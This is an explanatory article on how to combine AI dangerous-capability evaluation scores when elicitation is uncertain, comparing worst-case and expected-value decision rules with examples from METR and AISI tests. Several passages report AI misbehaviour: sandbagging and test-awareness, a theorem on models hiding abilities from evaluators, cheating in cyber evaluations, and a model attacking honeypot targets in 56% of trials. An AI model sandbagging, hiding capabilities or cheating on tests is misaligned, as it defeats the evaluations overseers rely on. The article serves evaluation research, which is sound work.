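# Combining AI capability evaluation results when elicitation is uncertain: worst-case and expected-value criteria

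## Why a capability test depends on how the model is elicited

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to severe harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers of the most advanced models and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before release. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. An early paper on the idea, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), proposed that developers find out both whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them harmfully.

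The tests take several forms. In a capture-the-flag exercise, which AISI runs among other tests, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes broader approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A developer can compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, or test a single skill that experts consider the bottleneck in an attack. It can also simulate a large part of the attack, for example by having novices attempt a series of laboratory steps with and without the model's help.

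These tests are all proxies. Ethics and cost often prevent an evaluator from running the real task from end to end, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, so the evaluator picks tasks that resemble it, though the resemblance can be loose. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This is indirect evidence that the model could help a user whose own experiment has failed.

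### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or a rule requires safeguards or forbids an action. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes setting a threshold as deciding when a capability becomes dangerous and makes the threat more likely to materialise. The level must be clear enough for at least an expert to recognise.

For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach this level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known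 flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI worried that this result was contaminated, it also built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra far outperformed its predecessor. In expert-led assessments, Astra chained newly discovered flaws into an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. People at the company judged that the evidence, taken together, matched the wording for "Critical"; they did not use a formula to derive that label from the benchmark score.

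A safety certification is a judgement, which the developer or an outside body may make, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Developers sometimes set out the grounds in a safety case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of running a system in a given setting are acceptable. Many of these arguments rely on tests in which the model did badly, and the method of testing matters most for those arguments.

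### What elicitation consists of

Elicitation is the work that evaluators do after training to bring out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists the common techniques:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts
- tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access
- generating several answers and choosing the best
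- an agent scaffold, which is a program that guides the model through repeated rounds of action and revision
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's work

Fine-tuning, a short course of extra training, is another elicitation technique. AISI cites research estimating that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Much of the work of elicitation is deciding which failures to take seriously. In its March 2024 guidelines, the evaluation organisation METR (2024) sorted failures into three kinds. Spurious failures have an easy and general fix, as when a bug cuts off the task instructions, or when the model refuses on ethical grounds and a little fine-tuning would stop it. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Trade-offs fall between the two, as when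 a model checks every step so carefully that it uses up its budget. METR advised evaluators to fix spurious failures or count those runs as successes, and to let a real failure stand only after a genuine attempt to fix it. It called its recommendations informed guesses, and the Frontier Model Forum has since recommended a similar classification. One difficulty with this scheme is that whether a failure counts as real depends partly on whether the evaluators can think of a fix.

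An elicitation method is one specified way of doing all this, including its budget of time, computing and attempts. For instance, AISI reported results in July 2026 on 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. In other work that summer, AISI found that raising the cap on computing changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and even how fast the field seemed to be advancing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly asks evaluators to document the elicitation procedure along with the system version, the environment and the criteria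 for success.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score a better feasible method would reach. Nobody observes it directly at the time of the test, but it becomes visible later if someone gets a higher score from the same model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) explains that a developer's score reflects its own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget, so a third party with better tools, more compute or different intuitions about the model can exceed it.

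### Why a success and a failure differ in weight

A model can break into a certain network if some feasible method lets it do so. A single genuine success proves that it can, but a failure rules out only the method tested. A negative result, where the dangerous capability did not appear or stayed below the threshold, is therefore less informative than a positive one.

AISI's tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, published in December 2026, produced both kinds of result. AISI had hardened the network and planted no attack route in it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's computers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test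 in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Astra's successes prove that the model can carry out the intrusion under the conditions of the test. Those conditions were generous because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded, and a router configuration error gave the attacker more access than AISI had intended. The successes don't show how Astra would fare against a staffed security team. Sol's failures show only that it did not succeed with AISI's agent and that agent's particular tools and budget. AISI described its results as minimum capabilities and noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve them.

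Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has elicited the model optimally. Their main example is a cyber benchmark on which a new scaffold multiplied one model's score. By October 2026, Mahran (2026) could describe this asymmetry in *What Lies Beyond Perception* as a commonplace of the field.

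A model can pass a capability test without having the capability. METR warned about memorised solutions and lucky guesses, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Success on a proxy task also proves only that the model can do that task.

A failure to elicit a capability is also evidence, and its strength depends on how reliably the method finds the capability when it is there. Suppose an evaluator gives even odds that a model has some ability. If the method would reveal it nine times in ten, a failure lowers the probability to about 9%, but if the method would reveal it only three times in ten, the probability falls only to about 41%. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failure is not strong evidence on its own. This is right as long as the detection rate is unknown, but an evaluator who had measured the rate could work out how strong the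 evidence is.

A safety case built on negative results has to argue that its tests were adequate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth it would need to work covertly against its overseers. Among other objections, the reviewers said that the case relied almost exclusively on behavioural tests and gave no argument that such tests were adequate for so serious a claim. They noted that traditional safety engineering would add other kinds of evidence, such as formal analysis and operating experience.

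### Four sources of uncertainty

A score can be uncertain for at least four separate reasons, which have different remedies. Evaluators are best at handling chance variation between runs. The same model with the same scaffold may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR gave the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task, and treated such a spread as a warning that something might be wrong with the task or the elicitation. AISI estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling its tasks and runs 1,000 times and measuring how much the result varies. More runs reduce the uncertainty from chance variation, because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent runs.

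Statistics of this kind work the same way for successes and failures. If attempts are independent, twelve successes in twelve attempts make a true success rate below about 78% implausible at the usual 95% level, and twelve failures make a rate above about 22% implausible. Both figures describe one method on one task. The asymmetry between positive and negative results arises when someone uses results for that method to draw conclusions about the model.

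The evaluator also does not know which elicitation method real users or attackers will use. AISI notes that malicious actors vary in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match their effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. This often means testing a version of the model with its refusals reduced, since even attackers with few resources can get around refusals. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators could probably elicit more than amateurs but might not match a state. They added that a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to elicit. Repeating the evaluator's method more times would not show which methods other people will choose.

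The best elicitation method may be one that nobody has tried yet, and even a thousand runs with today's scaffold cannot show what a model would achieve with next year's. Techniques often improve quickly after a model's release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for improvement or treating a test result as valid for a limited time. The problem is most serious for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, because a developer cannot recall them once someone finds a better method.

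Finally, the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging and has been observed in experiments. A model that can tell when it is being tested has more opportunity to sandbag, and this ability appears to be growing. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Repeating the test does not help if the model hides an ability in every run, because repetition only makes the wrong score more precise.

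Mahran's paper formalises this last worry. Suppose a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and perhaps more. If it also has accurate information about how the evaluator perceives inputs, it can answer as though it made no finer distinctions than the evaluator does, so its behaviour does not reveal the extra ability. A model that confuses two inputs the evaluator can distinguish must answer both in the same way, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. Tests can therefore show that a model misses distinctions its evaluator makes, but they cannot rule out that it is hiding an ability to make finer ones. Stronger elicitation does not change this, although an evaluator who can make finer distinctions might.

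The theorem concerns idealised agents whose replies depend only on the current input. It covers the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary but not sufficient for success at a task. It does not show that any existing model conceals anything, but it implies that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated.

### Capability, propensity and the certifier's question

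Sandbagging is a matter of propensity (what a model tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do). OpenAI tested the two separately in its work on Astra. It used ExploitBench to measure whether the model could write working attacks. To test propensity, it placed models in a simulated environment with very hard tasks and baited "honeypot" targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after the bait in 56% of those tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

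A model with dangerous capabilities can cause harm even if its own propensities are good, because a malicious user can supply the bad intentions. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Combining test scores mainly concerns capability in this sense, and propensity matters chiefly because the model may have held back during testing.

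Suppose an evaluator tries three elicitation methods on the same model, which solves 10%, 25% and 55% of a set of tasks under them. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve half. The highest score is above that threshold, but the average, 30%, is well below it. The evaluator did only a few runs, and no one knows which of the three methods an attacker would pick, whether a fourth would reach 80%, or whether the model showed its full ability under any of them. The certifier must decide from these doubtful scores whether the model is safe enough to release.

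## What is maximised and what is averaged

A certifier with several scores for one model has to reduce them to one figure to compare with the threshold, and then choose an action. Either step can use a maximum or an average. People who recommend "the worst case" or "the average" don't always say which step they mean, and the choice of step can change the decision.

In this invented example, an evaluator elicits a model with four methods. The model solves 10% of a set of tasks with method A, 20% with B, 30% with C and 50% with D. The capability threshold is 40%. The certifier expects one attacker and has estimated how likely that attacker is to use each method. If the attacker's method reaches the threshold, the attack does 100 units of harm, and otherwise it does none. Safeguards would prevent the harm completely, but the developer would pay a fixed cost, K, for them whatever the attacker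 does.

| Method | Score | Probability that the attacker uses it | Loss without safeguards | Loss with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.4 | 0 | K |
| B | 20% | 0.3 | 0 | K |
| C | 30% | 0.2 | 0 | K |
| D | 50% | 0.1 | 100 | K |

### Rules for scores and rules for actions

Call the method set M, and call the score under a method m s(m). The highest score is

max s(m), over every m in M

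and the weighted mean score is

Σ w(m) × s(m), where the weights w(m) add up to 1.

The highest score in the example is 50%. The mean, weighted by the attacker's probabilities, is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 50 = 21%. The model fails if judged by its highest score, although it passes on the mean. Neither figure includes how much harm an attack would do or what the safeguards would cost.

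Decision theory works with losses instead. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gave each pair of a decision and a possible state of the world a number for the loss that would follow if that state were the true one. In the example the decisions are to release the model with or without safeguards, and the states are the four methods that the attacker might use. Under the worst-case criterion, also known as Wald's rule or minimax, the certifier chooses the action a with the smallest value of

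max loss(a, m), over every m in M.

Under the expected-value criterion, the certifier chooses the action with the smallest value of

Σ p(m) × loss(a, m)

where p(m) is the probability that the attacker uses m. An encyclopedia entry, *Decision Theory*, gives the same formula with utilities in place of losses and treats the probabilities as the agent's own degrees of confidence, so they need not be measured frequencies. Wald regarded the second solution as optimal if the probabilities exist and the decision-maker knows them. Where they don't exist or nobody knows them, he thought minimax reasonable in general.

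Without safeguards, the largest possible loss in the example is 100 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With safeguards, both are K. The four rules then give these results:

| Rule | Comparison | K = 5 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 21% against 40% | no safeguards | no safeguards |
| Highest score | 50% against 40% | safeguards | safeguards |
| Smallest maximum loss | 100 against K | safeguards | safeguards |
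| Smallest expected loss | 10 against K | safeguards | no safeguards |

At a cost of 5, the expected-value criterion requires safeguards even though the mean score is well under the threshold. At a cost of 15, it permits release without them, but the worst-case criterion does not.

With two actions like these, the expected-value criterion is to add safeguards when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of the safeguards divided by the loss they prevent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a comparison of formulas for combining probability forecasts, uses this ratio to decide whether an answer needs review before release. An error in the probability matters only if it changes the action. A certifier who put method D at 0.07 instead of 0.1 would still decide correctly at K = 5 and at K = 15, but would wrongly omit safeguards at K = 8. In one of the paper's simulated settings, four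 ways of combining forecasts did equally well when review cost half the loss it prevented. When review cost a fifth of that loss, simple averaging of the forecasts led to an avoidable expense of 0.182, against a minimum of 0.165.

The highest-score rule and Wald's rule agree in the table, but they can disagree. If adding the safeguards meant a loss of 120, Wald's rule would favour release without them, because a certain loss of 120 is worse than a possible loss of 100. The model would still fail the highest-score rule, because its highest score would still be 50%. Sniedovich's tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin* describes a variant of Wald's rule that matches the highest-score rule more closely. A decision is admissible under this variant only if it meets a stated requirement in every state of the set, and the requirement takes priority over payoffs. For release without safeguards, the requirement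 would be that no method in the set reaches 40%.

Wald also proved that, under weak conditions, the minimax action is the one an expected-value reasoner would choose under the least favourable probabilities, meaning those that make the best achievable expected loss as large as possible. In the example, if the probability of D is p, the best achievable expected loss is the smaller of 100p and K. It reaches its maximum, K, once p is at least K/100. So when K is 15, a certifier who follows the worst-case criterion acts as if the attacker had at least a 15% chance of using D, even though the certifier's actual estimate was 10%.

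### Why the mean score can mislead

The mean score and the expected loss are easy to confuse because both contain an average, but the same change in scores can lower one and raise the other. Suppose method A improves to 45% and the other three methods fall to 0%. The mean score falls from 21% to 18%, but the expected harm without safeguards rises from 10 to 40 because the attacker's most likely method now reaches the threshold. If all four methods instead scored 21%, the mean would still be 21%, but the expected harm would be zero.

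The order of the calculation explains the discrepancy. If h(s) is the harm that follows from a score s, the expected harm is

Σ p(m) × h(s(m))

whereas someone who averages the scores first is working out

h(Σ p(m) × s(m)).

The two calculations agree for every set of scores and probabilities only if harm rises linearly with the score. If each percentage point of score added one unit of harm, both would give 21.

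Harm often follows a different pattern. In an example from Wald about inspecting a batch of goods, the loss from accepting the batch is zero until the proportion of defective items passes a certain level, and then grows with the excess. Suppose the model similarly caused one unit of harm for each percentage point its score exceeded 40%. The score under method D would then correspond to 10 units of harm, so the expected harm would be 1, but the harm calculated at the mean score of 21% would be zero.

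For any curve that gets steeper, as this one does, the harm at the mean score is never more than the expected harm and is usually less. The error is reversed for a curve that levels off, and it can go either way with a sharp threshold. If D scored 100% and the others 35%, the model would fail on its mean score of 41.5%, although the expected harm would still be only 10.

Uncertainty about the scores has a similar effect. Suppose method C scored 30%, but the evaluator did so few runs that there is a 30% chance its true score reaches the threshold. This adds 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 to the expected harm, bringing it to 16. That exceeds the safeguards' cost of 15, so the certifier should now add them. The mean score might not change, because C's true score could also be lower than measured.

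Averaging scores is therefore usually a worse rule than minimising expected loss. Averaging is reasonable when every success does about the same small amount of damage, as with many petty frauds, because total harm then follows the average success rate. Capability thresholds exist mainly for cases where total harm does not follow that average. Objections to averaging scores do not apply to the expected-value criterion, which at a cost of 5 gives the same answer as the worst-case criterion.

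### A worst case needs a named set

A worst case is the worst of some set, so the term is undefined until the evaluator names the set. If the evaluator in the example had tried only methods A, B and C, the highest score would have been 30% and the model would have passed.

An example from Sniedovich shows that the rule's choice can depend on a single scenario. Five projects would protect a public facility from natural disasters, at costs of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 million dollars. In each project's worst case among five disaster scenarios, cost and damage together come to 16, 15, 14, 13 and 12 million, so the rule selects the most expensive project. That project does better than the others only in the fifth scenario. Without that scenario, the worst totals become 9, 8, 8, 6 and 12 million, and the rule selects the 6-million project. The certifier has to either include a scenario or leave it out,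 because the rule cannot give an unlikely scenario less weight.

The narrowest set of elicitation methods to consider is the set that the evaluator tested. The highest score in this set is easy to report, but it depends on the evaluator's effort. Twenty rewordings of one prompt count as twenty methods but cover only a small part of the range of possible methods. Sniedovich similarly argues that an analyst who examines only a small neighbourhood around one estimate under severe uncertainty has to justify leaving out everything else.

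A second option is to maximise only over the methods available to a specified attacker, which requires the evaluator to state the attacker's skills, money and access. If method D involved fine-tuning and the attacker could reach the model only through a chat window, D would be excluded and the worst case would be 30%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers' policies partly on whether they justify their elicitation as matching what potential threat actors would do. One framework scored 50% on this item. It listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use among its techniques, but did not connect them to any model of how hard an attacker would try.

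In Sniedovich's general form of the rule, each decision can also have its own set of states. This suits release decisions, because publishing a model's weights lets anyone fine-tune it, which adds methods that a hosted service can block. If fine-tuning raises the highest score, a single "worst-case score" for open-weight and hosted release would be wrong for at least one of them.

The widest set contains all possible methods. Nobody can list them, and the only score that certainly bounds them is 100%. With 100% as the worst case, the certifier in the example would add safeguards at any cost below 100, whatever the tests found, so there would be no reason to run them. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) describes the same difficulty in robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for solutions that hold up under the worst case. A very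 large set produces very robust decisions that are sometimes too conservative to be practical.

Enlarging the set is one remedy, but the kind of possibility it contains also matters. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example of a solution that is robust for one set but, judged by another, is less robust than the ordinary solution, which ignores uncertainty. By analogy, a developer who prepared only for better prompts might be more exposed to fine-tuning than one who made no special preparation.

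An average also depends on which methods are included, and an evaluator can lower it by adding weak ones. The unweighted mean of the four scores is 27.5%, and a fifth method that scored zero would lower it to 22%. Adding a method cannot lower the highest score.

### Runs, tasks, methods and attackers

So far each method has had a single score, but that score is already a summary. An evaluator usually runs each task several times, uses many tasks, tries more than one method and considers more than one attacker. At each of these levels the evaluator can average, take the maximum or do something else, and the order of these operations affects the result.

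Suppose an evaluator tries two methods on two tasks, and each method solves one task that the other fails. Each method then averages 50%, which is also the highest average. If the evaluator instead takes the best method for each task and then averages over tasks, the result is 100%. Choosing the best method per task can never give a lower figure than taking the highest average. It is the right procedure for an attacker who can try both methods on every task, while the highest average suits an attacker who has to commit to one method.

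The Systemic Risk Index in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 models and 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. It mostly measures how safely models behave, so a low score is bad. Each model sees each item in reworded or reframed versions and in a simulated deployment. Dashboard users can switch between two summaries of the results. One averages the scores over all these conditions, while the other takes the lowest score for each item and then averages over the items. Models score 14 to 37 points lower on the second summary, and some change places in the ranking.

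Part of such a drop can come from chance. A model that answers safely nine times in ten, independently, under each of five equivalent conditions would score 90 on average. Its worst-case score would be about 59, because it would answer safely under all five only 59% of the time, even though no condition was harder than another. Faulty items can also lower the worst-case score. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of the altered items still tested the original harm, so the other 17% may have tested something else, and an unsafe answer to one of those would still count as the worst case. The index shows that the choice of summary matters a great deal, but the size of the drop reflects more than how much the models' behaviour depends on the framing.

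The number of attackers also affects the result. The running example has one attacker, with a 10% chance of using method D. Suppose there are two, who choose their methods independently, and the 100 units of harm follow if at least one succeeds. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so the expected harm is 19 and safeguards are worth a cost of 15. With ten attackers the chance is about 65%, although the average attacker is no more dangerous and the mean score is still 21%.

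Even Wald's minimax rule includes an average. Wald defined risk as the loss when a given state is true, averaged over the chance results of the experiment, plus the expected cost of the experiment. The rule then takes the maximum of this risk over the possible states. For a model evaluation, this would mean averaging over random variation between runs and taking the worst case over what more runs cannot settle, such as the attacker's choice of method.

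### METR's 2024 protocol

In March 2024 METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out substantial harmful tasks on its own. The protocol is now of historical interest, but it sets out each step clearly. It averages at some levels and takes the maximum at others.

METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a human. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, and every later level covers times four times as long as the one before, up to level 6, where tasks take 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator first averages the runs of each task to get a success rate, then averages the success rates within each level. The sum of these seven averages is a number L, and the time horizon in hours is

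H = 4^L / 60.

The formula is easiest to understand for a model that always succeeds on levels 0 to 2 and always fails above them. Its L is 3, and 4³ is 64 minutes, which is roughly the boundary between the tasks it can do and those it can't. Real models have a more gradual decline, as in the first of METR's example profiles:

| Level | Time a human needs | Success rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
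| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.8 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.5 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.1 | 3.34 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 3.34 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 3.34 |

L is therefore about 3.3, and H is 1.7 hours. Successes on harder levels offset failures on easier ones, so the horizon can hide successes on much longer tasks. Another of METR's profiles has a success rate of only 0.7 on level 1 but 0.3 on week-long tasks and 0.2 on month-long ones, and its horizon is 2.8 hours. A third profile has no successes on week-long or month-long tasks, but its horizon is 8.2 hours because it is more reliable on shorter ones. METR said the second, uneven profile should raise a red flag and evaluators should assume its total is misleading.

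METR had several reasons for averaging. The maximum over tasks is noisy, and one memorised solution could determine it. A test of whether the model ever succeeds would also vary too much between repetitions, and evaluators could more easily rerun it until they got the answer they wanted. METR agreed that a rise from 0% to 10% on a task should probably count for more than a rise from 70% to 80%. But most of its tasks were routine steps, and an autonomous system would have to chain dozens of them together. A model that succeeds at each step only one time in ten would almost never complete such a chain. For a task like building a biological weapon, where one success among many attempts is enough, METR suggested instead giving the model perhaps ten times the budget, to divide among attempts as it liked.

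However, the elicitation guidelines accompanying METR's protocol told evaluators who had several fine-tuned models or scaffolds to use the highest-performing version of the agent. They could run several versions and select the best, or run a few and explain why they expected those to do best. Evaluators could also count easily fixed failures as successes, which raises the score. They were not to lower the total by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat, and METR regarded a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming.

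Uncertainty from the runs also counted against the model. If a safety argument required 95% confidence that the score was below a threshold, and the confidence interval included the threshold, the evaluator had to do more runs or treat the model as above it. METR again used probabilities, however, to set the threshold. A developer would first decide what chance of catastrophe was acceptable, then estimate how likely an agent with a given score was to cause one, after adjusting the score for such things as later elicitation. METR was willing to defend only one provisional figure. It thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a risk of catastrophe above 0.1%. The model in the table had a horizon of 1.7 hours, so that figure would not have applied to it.

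METR has since replaced the sum of levels with a fitted curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The task length for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Which of the two figures is relevant depends on the threat, because an attacker who can retry cheaply needs less reliability than one who has a single chance.

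This average can fall when results improve. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner. The choice of tasks mattered even more, since the model's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks alone.

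METR still takes a maximum, but in a modified form. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff now choose a suitable scaffold on a small development set, then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Separating the sets prevents a lucky test result from determining the choice of scaffold. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

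## How much scores change with the elicitation method

The choice between the highest score and the average matters only if elicitation methods give different scores. Evaluators have measured this by running the same model on the same tasks with different methods. Some comparisons found no detectable difference, while one found a sevenfold difference. Sampling error aside, the weaker method's elicitation gap is at least as large as the measured difference.

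### METR's 2024 study

In 2024 METR studied how large a safety margin developers should add to a measured score to account for capability that an evaluation did not elicit. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, question answering and two very easy hacking exercises. It tested versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on these tasks, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task.

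The raw GPT-4 model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks in a simple agent scaffold. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% in the same scaffold. To improve on this, METR added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step and take the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. The success rate rose to 38%. The 30% and 38% figures each had a margin of error of 6 points, so the increase between them was not statistically significant.

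METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise a model's capability dramatically once a developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. METR thought the gaps it measured might be too large, because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% was probably too low. It had also kept some task families because a similar agent had succeeded on them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. The gaps might instead be too small, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface and left out many obvious techniques. In addition, few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities, which OpenAI's own training might have developed less fully. METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

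With GPT-4, two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold. An evaluator who had used either agent unmodified would have underestimated GPT-4's capabilities and seen no sign of the error.

### Agent software

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the agents that AI developers sell to programmers outperform METR's general-purpose scaffolds, a question raised by sceptics of METR's later work. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where several copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step.

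Neither Claude Code nor Codex measurably increased the time horizon. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%. METR worried that Claude Code had run short of tokens, but the preliminary estimate barely changed when METR quadrupled the budget to 32 million.

One explanation is that these products are designed for a human to check in from time to time. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also described its adaptations of both products as rough, and thought that prompts discouraging the agents from giving up early might help moderately. A comparison that finds no significant difference can miss a moderate one, but METR had also seen no major improvement in its earlier tests of these products.

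The choice of scaffold had a much larger effect in an experiment with other tasks. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds: ReAct; one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater; and one that had the model write a complete plan before acting.

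On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A software fault stopped some of the Claude runs, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. Excluding the affected runs increased the difference on the harder questions to 22 points for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, but reduced Opus's difference on the easier questions from 13 points to 3.

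With the faulty runs excluded, Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from the planning scaffolds on the harder questions. This went against Starace's prediction, made before collecting the data, that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The best scaffold also depended on the model's developer. The planner, actor and rater beat ReAct on the harder questions for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Better elicitation did not always cost more, since Gemini with a plan written in advance was both the most accurate combination on the harder questions and the cheapest.

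The smaller differences in this experiment are weak evidence that one scaffold is better than another. Even if all three were equally good, chance would produce an average gap of up to about 5 points between the best and worst scores with 258 attempts per scaffold, which is close to the result for GPT-5.5. Chance can't explain the 28-point gap, but differences in tools might explain part of it, because ReAct browsed the web differently from the other two scaffolds. To save money, Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

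### Token budgets

METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would have made little difference in 2024. That changed for leading models around November 2025, at least on cyber tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests, run with the evaluation company Irregular, that used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

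AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains became steadily more expensive. Even so, an attempt with the full 50 million tokens available cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations become expensive because evaluators repeat many tasks many times, whereas an attacker may care about only one target.

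A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as a change in time horizon, which it defined as the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. A rule requiring safeguards at 10 hours would therefore apply to these models only if the larger budget were used. It would not apply if the two results were averaged, because the average is about 8 hours.

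The effect is much weaker on some other kinds of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than published evaluations normally allow. They kept to one simple scaffold and made five attempts at each task with feedback on the answers and five without. The average gains in percentage points were as follows:

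| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

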